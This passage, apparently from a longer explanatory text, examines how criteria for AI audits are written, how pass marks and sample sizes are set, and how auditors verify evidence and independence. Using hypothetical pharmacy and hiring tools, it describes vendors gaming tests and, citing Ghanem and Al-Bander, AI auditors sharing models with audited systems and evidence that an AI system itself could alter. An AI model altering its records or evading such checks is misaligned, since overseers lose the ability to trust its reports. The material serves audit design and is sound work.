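Detailed criteria are also difficult to write for a scheme that covers several countries, because the law differs between them and keeps changing. ForHumanity uses the phrase "Relevant Legal Frameworks" so that a criterion can require the auditee to follow whichever laws on equality or data protection apply, without naming each one. ForHumanity argues that this keeps its criteria binary and stops them from becoming "brittle", since it could not track every change in the law worldwide.

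The drawback is that nobody can tell from the criterion alone what the auditee has to do. Someone must first work out which laws apply, and they can get this wrong. For example, ForHumanity's own manual gives socioeconomic status as a protected characteristic in Scotland. Britain's Equality Act does not list it as one, though Scotland does require certain public bodies to consider socioeconomic disadvantage in strategic decisions. Two auditors who disagreed about this would test the same system for different kinds of discrimination.

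The protection is also weaker where the law is weaker. ForHumanity says it supports gender equality but will leave it out of its criteria for countries that do not hold that principle, because it leaves such choices to governments. A woman rejected by a hiring tool because of her sex suffers much the same harm in those countries as elsewhere, but an audit there would not check for it.

Auditors can recover some of the lost precision by listing the applicable laws before they start. ForHumanity requires the certification plan to identify the applicable legal framework. For certificates valid across the EU, the EDPB wants the scheme owner to explain how it compiled its list of national rules, review the list regularly and keep dated versions. An outsider can then check whether an auditor overlooked a law. A dated list does not make a vague law more precise, so a criterion that relies on such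 a law is still vague.

### Rules and principles

Accountants have long argued whether standards should be precise rules or broad principles. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the question. SEC staff reported in 2003 that precise rules, especially those with percentage limits, can provide a "roadmap" for companies that want to obey the letter of a standard while evading its purpose.

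The staff's example was an old American standard for mergers, which allowed companies to use an accounting method called pooling of interests only if they met twelve conditions. A company that acquired 90% of another through an exchange of shares could qualify, while one that acquired 89% could not. Two nearly identical mergers could therefore look very different in the accounts. The staff called this kind of comparability "illusory", which is a serious objection to the idea that binary criteria make organisations easy to compare.

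The staff also rejected standards that contain only principles, because these give companies and auditors too little guidance to apply them consistently. They recommended "objectives-oriented" standards, which state their purpose, provide enough detail for consistent use, allow few exceptions and avoid percentage limits. They acknowledged that nobody could test this approach directly before adopting it, so they based their recommendation on economic reasoning and experience in accounting.

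The advice against percentages fits AI audits less well. A company can acquire another 1% of the shares without changing the nature of the merger, but a vendor normally has to improve its chatbot to reduce missed emergencies from 6% to 5%. If the vendor chooses the test messages, however, it can lower the rate by replacing a few hard ones with easy ones. A numerical criterion is therefore risky mainly when the auditee can meet it without making anyone safer.

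Precise rules may not even lead to consistent verdicts. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, studied nursing home regulation and found that regulators do not necessarily enforce precise rules more reliably than vague standards. They describe how efforts to make one part of the law more reliable can make the whole less so. This could happen, for example, if inspectors have more rules than they can check and each concentrates on different ones.

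Their work followed a study of how inspectors rated Australian nursing homes against just 31 government standards. Braithwaite, Braithwaite and colleagues (1991), in *The Reliability and Validity of Nursing Home Services*, found very strong support for the reliability of the standards in general but had doubts about some. Broad standards might work less well for AI auditors who see mainly documents and test scores, because they may have less shared evidence to judge from than inspectors who can see a home's rooms and talk to its residents.

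An auditee may meet the wording of even a carefully written criterion and still defeat its purpose. The EDPB expects this to happen occasionally. It advises an auditor who doubts that the result complies with the law to record the finding and the improvements needed, even if the auditee met the criterion. The auditee then cannot claim it was not warned, and whoever maintains the scheme learns which criterion to revise.

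### One criterion, written three ways

The pharmacy could word its criterion about emergencies in any of these ways.

| Version | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Too vague | The chatbot responds suitably to medical emergencies. |
| Too narrow | If a message contains "chest pain", "overdose" or "can't breathe", the chatbot displays "Call 112" in red above the text box within one second. |
| Workable | Before any new version of the chatbot goes live, the pharmacy tests it with 200 new messages in which customers describe emergencies in everyday language. A pharmacist who does not work for the vendor writes the messages, based on a published list of emergency symptoms. In at least X% of cases, the chatbot's first reply tells the customer to call the local emergency number and does not recommend a product. The pharmacy keeps the messages, the replies and the version number. |

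With a vague criterion, one auditor might accept "You may want to see a doctor" as a suitable reply to someone with chest pain, and another might not. The EDPB gives a similar example of a bad criterion, which asks for "a suitable encryption scheme" and a record of its use. It suggests that a better one would specify the scheme, the tests, the checks during live use and how an auditor can confirm that the organisation uses the scheme.

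Auditors would probably all reach the same verdict with the narrow version, but it protects few people. A customer who writes "it feels like someone is sitting on my chest" uses none of the three phrases. The vendor could pass by adding a simple word filter, without making the chatbot better at recognizing emergencies. The criterion would also fail a chatbot that immediately connects the customer to an ambulance dispatcher, which might be safer than showing a number. It makes no sense for a telephone chatbot, which has no text box. The EDPB warns against criteria so narrow that they exclude systems with a different design but the same purpose.

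The workable version specifies the result and the test but leaves the design to the vendor. "The local emergency number" adapts to each country without becoming vague, because auditors can look it up. Using new test messages for each version of the chatbot makes it harder for the vendor to prepare it for the test. The dispatcher example shows that even this wording may need an exception, which the pharmacy should add before the audit. The pharmacy also needs a second criterion for ordinary questions, since a chatbot that told every customer with a cold to call an ambulance would pass the first.

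Writing and checking 200 messages may be too much for a single pharmacy. The EDPB wants criteria to suit small organisations as well as large ones, but it warns that a certificate loses value if assessors save money by examining less. The vendor could pay for one independent test of each version and share the results with the pharmacies that use it. Each pharmacy would then only have to show that it uses the tested version with the same settings, and test any changes it makes.

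## Where does the pass mark come from?

Under the criterion for the hypothetical interview tool, the software may wrongly cut off at most X% of recorded answers from applicants who stammer. Someone still has to choose X, because testing can measure how often the tool fails but cannot determine how often it should be allowed to fail.

### Four places to find a number

Legislators or regulators can set the pass mark in law, and it is then the same for every vendor. Such legal limits are rare for AI, and they may not address the risk being audited. For example, the American four-fifths rule compares how often an employer selects applicants from different groups, so it wouldn't show whether applicants could finish their answers.

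The state of the art is roughly what good current products and practices achieve. If competing tools wrongly cut off 1% of answers from people who stammer, a vendor whose tool cuts off 6% will struggle to defend it. Leading vendors and the committees that write technical standards have the most influence over a limit set this way. The limit tightens as technology improves, without a change in the law. But if every vendor develops its software with only fluent speakers, they could all cut off 15% of these answers and treat that as normal.

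The employer could also measure the process the tool replaces. Suppose its recruiters interrupt 4% of answers from applicants who stammer during telephone interviews. Setting the tool's limit at 4% could still leave these applicants worse off, because on the telephone an applicant can say that she hadn't finished. Recruiters also differ, so someone who meets an impatient one may find a more patient one at another employer. If many employers buy the same tool, it could interrupt her every time she applies for a job.

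Finally, applicants who stammer could say what rate of interruptions they would accept. Their answer probably depends on what happens after they are cut off. They might accept almost no interruptions if being cut off means they lose the job, but a 1% rate if they can resume with one click. Some may insist on zero. A few volunteers also cannot consent for everyone else. *The AI Act* (Mantelero, 2025) discusses the EU's decision to move away from a broader approach centred on whether society finds AI acceptable.

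| Source | Who decides | Limit for the invented tool |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislators or regulators | None exists |
| State of the art | Mostly leading vendors and standards committees | 1% |
| Human process | The employer, which chooses what to measure | 4% |
| Affected people | Applicants who stammer | 1%, if they can resume an answer |

The human figure works best as a minimum standard. Using a tool that does worse than the recruiters it replaces would need a very strong justification, but doing slightly better than them is a weak result if other tools do far better. The invented employer therefore chooses 1% and requires a button for resuming an answer.

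### What the AI Act leaves to the provider

The EU AI Act requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of a high-risk system, "is judged to be acceptable", but it gives no number for what is acceptable (European Commission, *Article 9*). Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate and train the organisations that use the system.

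The overall risk needs its own judgement because small risks add up. If ten independent faults each spoil 1% of answers, the share of answers with at least one fault is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

The Act leaves open who judges whether a risk is acceptable. Under the draft European standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, the provider does. The standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers set these criteria for the system's intended purpose and for foreseeable misuse, and take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account when deciding whether the system is fit for the market. This approach comes from product safety, where ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) also requires device manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk and leaves the level to them.

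It makes sense to leave the number out of a general standard, because no single figure could suit both an interview tool and a surgical robot. But a criterion is "objective" as long as someone else can check it, so "at most 20% of answers" is as objective as "at most 1%". The Act also lets providers of hiring tools carry out their own conformity assessment, so the vendor could choose the limit, run the test and declare that its tool passed. Developers of the most advanced AI models can similarly choose their own capability thresholds.

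An auditor can still ask when the vendor set its limit, what evidence it used and whether it considered better products. But the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on reducing risks "as far as possible", compares the state of the art to a pressure valve, because a company that matches it can claim to have done enough. The institute doubts that standards bodies and big technology companies have the human rights expertise or political legitimacy to decide what counts as enough.

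*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects acceptable residual risk to an older principle from safety regulation, that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company following this principle keeps reducing a risk until further improvement would cost far more than it is worth. If the vendor could lower its cut-off rate from 0.8% to 0.4% by changing one setting, it should do so under this principle, whereas a fixed pass mark of 1% gives it no reason to, because it already meets that limit.

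### How the draft standard treats rights

A provider also needs a way to judge how serious an interference with a fundamental right is. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), an earlier draft of the EU's standard on quality management, reproduces the definition of severity from a working draft of prEN 18228. For risks to fundamental rights, severity covers the nature and strength of the harm, the number of people at risk, and whether anyone can remedy the harm. It also covers whether those people are under 18 or disproportionately at risk from the system for another reason.

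For the interview tool, these considerations conflict. Few applicants stammer, which makes the scale of the harm look small, but those who do are disproportionately at risk, and a rejection is hard to undo. The definition gives no weights, so two vendors could reach different conclusions from the same facts.

The working draft also says that verifying how a provider has handled risks to rights "can include" consulting affected people or organisations that represent them, testing in real-world conditions, and review by independent experts. A provider could therefore do none of these and still follow the text. The May 2026 draft of prEN 18228 has an informative annex on setting acceptability criteria for interferences with fundamental rights. In a standard, an informative annex offers guidance and imposes no requirements.

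### Which standards and duties apply, and when

Only the standard on quality management, EN 18286, is finished. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the European standards bodies approved it in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July and linked it to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the EU's Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it.

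Providers that follow a standard listed there are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. EN 18286 covers requirements for how a company organises its work. A vendor could have exemplary procedures for approving, documenting and reviewing a cut-off of 20%.

The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026), the drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. The German standards body closed its comment period only in November (DIN, 2026).

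These delays helped to postpone the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

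These rules cover a system that was on the market before its date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The invented vendor could therefore start selling its tool to private customers in November 2027, leave the design unchanged and never have to meet the Act's requirement of acceptable risk for them. An auditor would need another basis for holding the tool to that requirement, such as the employer's contract.

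### A minimum grade instead of a number

Germany's MISSION KI standard, published in November 2025, sets a minimum grade for each criterion based on how much protection people need. The national academy of science and engineering, acatech, developed it with federal funding. According to *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, the standard is voluntary and mainly for small companies whose systems fall below the AI Act's high-risk threshold.

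The employer's interview tool is above that threshold. But suppose the vendor also sells an app for practising interviews at home, and no employer sees the scores. The vendor first describes the app's purpose, components and setting. It then rates the need for protection as high, moderate or low. It can rule out some topics as irrelevant, but never reliability. It grades the app from A to D, using a tree like the one in VDE SPEC 90012, and finally compares each grade with the minimum.

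A high need requires an A. If a moderate need requires at least a B and a low need at least a C, the result for three of the criteria might look like this.

| Criterion | Need for protection | Minimum grade | App's grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility and universal design | High | A | B | Fail |
| Performance and robustness | Moderate | B | B | Pass |
| Traceability and documentation | Low | C | B | Pass |

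The app fails even though it got a B for everything. VDE SPEC 90012 would average the three B's to a B, but it sets no pass mark. MISSION KI adds a minimum and prevents good documentation from making up for poor accessibility.

However, the vendor rates the need for protection itself, and outside validation is optional. The vendor could rate the need for accessibility as moderate because nobody loses a job in a practice session, and the same B would then pass. People who stammer might object that an app that keeps interrupting them could discourage them from applying for jobs at all. A careful auditor would examine this rating before the grades.

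The OECD describes the verdict as a plausibility check that does not quantify residual risk. A pass means the documented measures seem appropriate for the need, so it would not indicate how often the app cuts people off. It also applies only to the version assessed and lapses if the intended purpose changes, for instance if the vendor starts selling practice scores to employers.

### How many recordings support a limit of 1%?

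The hypothetical employer wants to know the actual rate at which the software wrongly cuts off answers. Suppose the vendor plays 100 recordings to the software and it cuts off none. The observed rate is 0%, but software that wrongly cuts off 2% of answers would also make no mistakes on 100 recordings 13% of the time.

The vendor therefore needs a result that a tool at the limit would rarely achieve. "Rarely" conventionally means at most 5% of the time, which gives 95% confidence. If all n recordings pass, the condition is:

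0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that works is 299. With 298 recordings, a tool that cuts off exactly 1% of answers would get a perfect result slightly more than 5% of the time.

The 95% means that a tool with a cut-off rate of 1% or more will pass the test at most 5% of the time. The chance that a passing tool is good enough is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how many bad tools vendors submit.

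A larger test can allow some failures. If n is the number of recordings and k is the number of failures, the result supports a rate below 1% when:

P(at most k failures in n recordings, if the true rate is 1%) ≤ 0.05

With 1,000 recordings and four failures, this probability is 2.9%, so the vendor passes. With five failures it is 6.6%, so the vendor does not pass, even though the observed failure rate is only 0.5%. The 95% upper confidence limit, the highest rate compatible with the result at that confidence level, is about 1.05% here. To pass with five failures, the vendor would have needed at least 1,049 recordings.

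Small tests are also hard on good tools. The table shows how often tools with different true rates would pass each test.

| True cut-off rate | No failures in 299 | At most 4 failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 74% | More than 99% |

A tool with half the permitted cut-off rate would fail the smaller test more than three times out of four, and its vendor might reasonably complain that the test is unfair. The remedy is to collect more recordings, since a more lenient rule would also pass bad tools more often.

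The pass mark depends on who bears the burden of proof. So far, the vendor has had to show that the rate is below 1%. If the auditor instead had to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 1%, the vendor would fail only with 16 or more cut-offs in 1,000 recordings. With 5 to 15 cut-offs, neither side can prove its case. A criterion of "at most 1%, based on 1,000 recordings" doesn't specify who must prove what, and the parties will probably discover their disagreement only after a result such as 8 cut-offs. The vendor should bear the burden of proof, because a wrong pass harms applicants who had no say in the test.

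The invented pharmacy's first criterion required that the chatbot give a dose for a child in none of 300 conversations. Meeting it would support the claim that the chatbot does this in fewer than 1% of such conversations, but not that it never does. To get below one in 1,000 at the same confidence, the pharmacy would need 2,995 conversations without such a dose.

### What the calculation assumes

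The recordings must be independent, meaning that one result does not help to predict another. Suppose the vendor has 1,000 recordings from only 20 people, with 50 answers each. The system may repeatedly cut off someone with long blocks and never cut off someone with short ones, so 50 answers from one person contain much less information than answers from 50 people.

Statisticians often allow for this with a design effect. If m is the number of recordings per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 to 1, then:

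effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 50 recordings per person and a ρ of 0.1, the 1,000 recordings are equivalent to about 169 independent ones. Even with no failures, they would only support a failure rate below about 1.8%. If each person's results were always identical, the effective sample would be 20 and the upper limit almost 14%. The vendor can avoid the problem by using one recording from each of 299 people, but it may struggle to recruit that many people who stammer.

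The recordings must also represent the answers that the tool will process in use. If the vendor's volunteers all have a mild stammer, a tool that cuts off only people with a severe one will pass whether the vendor uses 299 recordings or 30,000. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct an unrepresentative selection. If the criterion sets a separate 1% limit for people with a severe stammer, the vendor needs at least 299 recordings from that group alone.

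A vendor could also repeat the 299-recording test with fresh recordings until its tool passes. A tool with a true rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so the auditor should ask to see every test, including the failed ones.

### Can a right have a failure rate?

A 1% limit lets the tool cut off one in a hundred answers from people who stammer. If a cut-off can amount to discrimination, the criterion appears to allow some discrimination. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difficulty of regulating AI by risk mainly to the kinds of risk involved, including those to fundamental rights.

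A violation of a right is still unlawful when it is rare. Recording 99 other answers correctly does not compensate an applicant who was rejected after the software misrecorded hers, and neither do faster interviews for fluent speakers. Rights exist partly to protect people from having their interests outweighed by benefits to others.

But a rule that allowed no failures would also exclude human recruiters, who interrupt people too. And no test, however large, can show that the failure rate is zero, so an auditor could never confirm that a vendor had met the rule.

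I think the mistake is to let one number answer two questions.

The 1% limit determines whether the employer may use the tool. The process criterion separately covers what the employer owes an applicant whom the tool has cut off, and it applies however low the overall rate is.

Some violations should not be permitted, however rare they are. If the software recognised stammers and deducted points for them, the vendor could not excuse this by showing that it affected only one applicant in 1,000. The criterion should prohibit the feature, and the auditor should look for it in the design as well as in the test results.

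### A margin of error for every criterion

A test before release also gives little information about later changes. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) propose that auditors quantify the uncertainty attached to each criterion and keep monitoring the risk that a deployed system violates it. For the interview tool, a monthly report might give an estimated cut-off rate of 0.6% with an upper limit of 0.9%. The vendor would have to intervene once the risk crossed an agreed threshold, and use the results to improve the next version.

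The assumption of independent, similar data often fails after deployment. Users adapt to a system, the mix of users changes, and the correct answers may arrive late or never. For example, applicants who hear about the three-second limit might start filling their pauses with "um". Vadlamani and colleagues point to conformal methods, some of which need only exchangeable data, meaning that reordering the observations doesn't change their joint probability. This assumption is weaker than independence, but it also fails if this year's applicants pause differently from last year's.

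Frequent checks bring false alarms as well. If each monthly check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The paper refers to sequential methods that control such errors when auditors look at the data repeatedly.

Better statistics, such as a margin of error around each figure, cannot settle a dispute over which criterion to use. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, had racial disparities in its false positive rates. Its developer replied that COMPAS was fair under another definition, based on calibration across groups. Vadlamani and colleagues recount that an auditing tool supported both sides' claims, because each side had specified fairness differently.

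The proposal is a research agenda and sets no thresholds or sample sizes, so the invented employer would still have to choose its 1% threshold and find enough data. Ten of its 1,000 applicants a year stammer, and each interview has five questions, so it would collect 50 relevant answers a year. Reaching 299 would take about six years, even if answers from the same person counted as independent. The vendor could reach that number much sooner by pooling results from all its customers, provided they use the same version and settings.

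## How does an auditor check that a criterion is met?

The vendor of the hypothetical interview tool reports that its newest version wrongly cut off 4 of 1,000 recorded answers from applicants who stammer, which meets the employer's 1% limit. An auditor still has to check whether the figure is true and whether it describes the software that applicants will use. They must also check that the employer keeps its promises to the applicants whom the software still cuts off.

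### From scoping to a certificate

Lam and colleagues divide a criterion audit into five steps. In the first, scoping, the auditor uses a questionnaire or staff interviews to learn how the system works. The auditor might discover, for example, that the vendor rents its speech recognition from another company, which can update it without notice.

In the second step, the auditee submits documents and the auditor forms a preliminary view on each criterion. For the interview tool, the auditor would ask for:

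- the version number and the employer's settings, including the pause limit
- the results of every test of that version, including any that the vendor abandoned or repeated
- the 1,000 recordings, with the speakers' own marks for where each answer ends
- an account of how the vendor found the speakers, how many recordings each one made and how severe their stammers are
- the tool's log of applicants who reported that they had not finished, and the employer's record of offers and decisions

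The third step is to verify that this evidence is true. The auditor might read official communication logs, or watch the auditee repeat a calculation during an interview. A spreadsheet showing four failures could pass the second step but still fail this one if the vendor cannot reproduce the count.

The auditor then publishes a report that gives the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. It can also describe the scope, the work done and the auditor's independence. The auditee may review the report before publication, but only for factual errors and important omissions. The system then receives a certificate that records whether it passed or failed.

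Published reports often lack the details a reader needs to judge the work. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 0 to 2 for how thoroughly they disclosed such details. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Many of these reports came from developers and were not audits in the strict sense. But the same omissions would weaken an audit report, because a reader can't judge a finding of no problems without knowing how much time and access the auditor had.

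### Testing the system or checking the auditee's tests

An auditor can test the system, which Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, or examine how well the auditee tested it, which is indirect verification. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on indirect verification, partly because it is more efficient, since a company may use hundreds of algorithms and already have an internal team that tests them.

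Their other reason is independence. An auditor who designs a test and then vouches for its rigour is judging their own work. For example, an auditor who chose unsuitable recordings for the interview tool might be less likely than others to notice the mistake.

This argument does not require the vendor to do the testing, because one auditor could run the test and another review it. Lam and colleagues also concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping, where an auditor approves whatever the auditee submits. The danger is greatest when the auditee both pays the auditor and chooses what to test.

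They allow auditors to combine the two approaches, which would take little effort here. The vendor could replay all 1,000 recordings while the auditor watches. If there were time for only 100, chosen at random, and the vendor had concealed 20 failures among the 1,000, the auditor would still have an 88% chance of finding at least one discrepancy.

A replay cannot show whether the vendor tuned its software to those particular recordings. The auditor could check this with 60 new recordings, each from a different person whom the vendor has never recorded. That is too few to confirm a cut-off rate below 1%, but enough to reveal a much higher rate among new speakers. A tool that cuts off 10% of new speakers would have an 86% chance of cutting off at least four of the 60, compared with 0.3% for a tool at the 1% limit.

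### What each kind of evidence can establish

For the cut-off rate, the kinds of evidence run roughly from weakest to strongest as follows.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A policy requiring a test of each version | The vendor has decided to test | Whether anyone did |
| An interview with the engineer who ran the test | How the vendor carried it out, and where to look for problems | Whether the engineer remembers correctly and is candid |
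| A dated log of the test | Which version the vendor tested, when, and with what result | Whether the log is complete and unaltered |
| A re-run on the same recordings | The reported result is correct for those recordings | Whether the vendor chose suitable recordings |
| An independent test on new recordings | How the tool treats speakers whom the vendor did not choose | How far chance affected the result |

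The order changes for other criteria. If the log shows that the employer offered an applicant a second interview, the applicant may be the only person who can say that the offer never arrived.

How far an auditor can trust a log also depends on how well it is protected against changes. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that a system's operator can often rewrite ordinary logs. If an outside party holds a cryptographic fingerprint of each log, an auditor can detect later changes, but the operator could still have invented an entry before recording it. Special hardware can make that detectable too by certifying which software produced the record.

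Even an authentic record can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that used software to check 3,413 of its own public web addresses. It excluded 82 because the software might have read only part of the content. For 74 of these, the software had stopped at exactly the maximum size it could read. A valid signature on such a record would cover only the beginning of the page.

The interview tool has the same weakness. Its stored recordings end when the software stops listening, so an auditor can't hear what an applicant said afterwards. To find wrongful cut-offs in real interviews, the auditor needs evidence from outside the recordings, such as applicants' reports of whether they had finished.

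### How much evidence is enough?

ISAE 3000, the standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, requires evidence to be sufficient in amount and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. For example, 10,000 recordings of fluent speakers would be a large amount of evidence, but they would not be relevant to the cut-off rate.

An error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people relying on the audit. If the vendor reported no failures when there were two, it would still pass with the correct count, though the auditor should ask how the mistake happened. Reporting four failures when there were five would be a material error, because five failures in 1,000 recordings are too many to show that the failure rate is below 1%.

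To decide where to look hardest, auditors consider three risks, which the EU's rules for auditing online platforms also use. Inherent risk is the chance that a problem arises in the first place. Control risk is the chance that the auditee's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors traditionally combine them like this:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

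Suppose there is a 30% chance that an update makes the interview tool worse, the vendor's checks miss half of such problems, and the auditor misses a fifth of those that remain. The audit risk is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3%. If the vendor had no useful checks, the auditor could miss no more than a tenth of the problems to keep the risk at 3%. In practice, these figures are mostly judgements.

Auditors can also offer different levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the auditee complies in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest the auditee doesn't comply. That statement can be true even if the auditor had little chance of discovering a problem, so a reader who sees only the word "assured" may expect too much.

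The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires auditors to provide reasonable assurance. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, notes that few precedents exist for applying such a high standard to qualitative aspects of how a company works. The rules also require auditors to check that platforms' transparency reports contain no material errors, but do not define what makes an error material.

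The auditor can check the employer's process criterion by examining a sample of cases. Suppose 400 applicants reported during the year that they had not finished an answer. If the employer ignored 5% of these reports, a random sample of 59 would have at least a 95% chance of including an ignored one.

An auditor who samples from the tool's log of unfinished answers and follows each case to the final decision can find applicants who never heard back. The employer's list of second interviews would include only applicants who had been offered one.

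### Who may audit, and what ISO certifies

According to Zornetta, the DSA bars auditors who have provided non-audit services to the platform in the previous twelve months. It forbids fees that depend on the result and limits the relationship between a platform and its auditor to ten consecutive years. Auditors must have expertise in risk management and the technology. Few firms meet all these conditions, and the platform still chooses and pays its auditor.

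New York City's rules for hiring tools exclude auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the companies that use or sell it. Lam and colleagues warn that an auditor who adopts stricter rules than the law requires risks losing clients to less demanding competitors.

Two international standards deal with certification more generally. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its work with AI. A certificate shows that an organisation has such a system. Like the EU's quality management standard, ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how often the interview tool may cut people off.

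ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the bodies that issue these certificates, adding AI-specific requirements to the general standard for certifiers of management systems. According to BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, it sets out the competence auditors need and is intended to make their assessments more rigorous and consistent. BSI reports that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and that AI developers provide many of these services, which raises doubts about their independence. BSI has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells certification under ISO/IEC 42001.

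### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that rules about money and relationships are no longer enough, because auditors increasingly use AI to examine other AI. Suppose the auditor of the interview tool uses software to mark where each of the 1,000 answers ends. If that software relies on the same speech model as the tool, it may wrongly mark the same long pauses as endings and report no errors.

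In September 2026 they proposed grading independence on three scales, from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology does it share with the auditee? | Who could have altered the evidence undetected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee's system or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and hosting | The AI system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or provider, through ordinary logs |
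| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee pays | At most a cloud provider | The provider, but only before recording the evidence |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No AI components, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who can compromise the certifying hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 0 if it uses the auditee's own model and relies on the system's account of itself. If either side withholds details of its technology, the second grade cannot exceed 1.

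The second scale rests on a simple calculation. Let p be the chance that each of two AI systems misses a fault, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then:

P(both miss it) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two systems each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of faults. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1, the second system adds nothing. Adding more auditors of the same kind therefore helps little, just as 50 recordings from one person contain less information than 50 from different people. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families together provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

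Under this proposal, AI systems may gather evidence and suggest explanations, but they may not issue the opinion. A named person with the authority to withhold the opinion has to sign it. When an AI agent does the auditing, the auditors grade that agent in the same way, by asking who controls it, what it shares with the systems it examines, and whether anyone could have changed its records.

To illustrate the scales, Ghanem and Al-Bander built a mathematical model of an AI agent that checks invoices. An internal team audits the agent with a second agent from the same model family, using ordinary logs. In the model, this audit finds and reports 5.9% of the missed faults that leave traces in the logs, and none of those that require tamper-evident records.

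The 5.9% is an estimate that depends on assumed values, including a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds. Varying two of these values gives estimates from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 5.9% also leaves out any faults that the human auditors would find themselves.

The model also shows a problem with using the lowest grade as a threshold. Ghanem and Al-Bander's provisional minimum for high-risk systems is a 2 on every scale, and in the model an audit with those grades catches at least 45.8% of each type of fault. An internal team with a 1 for control and 3s for technology and evidence catches at least 51.6% but falls short of the minimum. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore treat the minimums as placeholders and want auditors to publish all three grades. A high grade does not make the audit's questions sensible, and they warn that it may produce only "well-attested irrelevance". Brundage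 and colleagues have proposed a different scale, AI Assurance Levels, for audits of the most advanced AI developers.

### Broad duties without settled criteria

The first audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA) show what auditors do when a law is too general to test. The Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. It covers much more than AI, but it does require them to assess the risks of recommender systems, the algorithms that select what people see. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks", such as risks to children and to freedom of expression, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks.

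An audit opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor without enough evidence can decline to give one. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the Act's requirement that any opinion other than "positive" come with recommendations and a timetable. The platform must then correct the deficiencies and publish what it has done in an implementation report, as *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) describes.

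KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself.

| | Reports published in 2024 | Reports published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 (84%) | 19 (83%) |
| Positive overall, with or without comments | 1 (5%) | 2 (9%) |
| No overall opinion | 2 (11%) | 2 (9%) |
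| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

In an earlier article, KPMG counted 18 negative reports in the first round, probably because it included the two without an overall opinion.

Most overall opinions were negative even though auditors rated most individual duties positively, because a single failed duty can make the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 80 duties, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative opinion, its chance of avoiding all of them would be:

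0.94⁸⁰ ≈ 0.7%

In practice, failures are concentrated on some platforms, so more platforms avoid them than this suggests. Readers still learn little from the overall opinion about how serious the failures are. In 2025, platforms most often failed in their duty to notify people promptly of decisions about content they had reported, and of how to challenge those decisions. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of reports.

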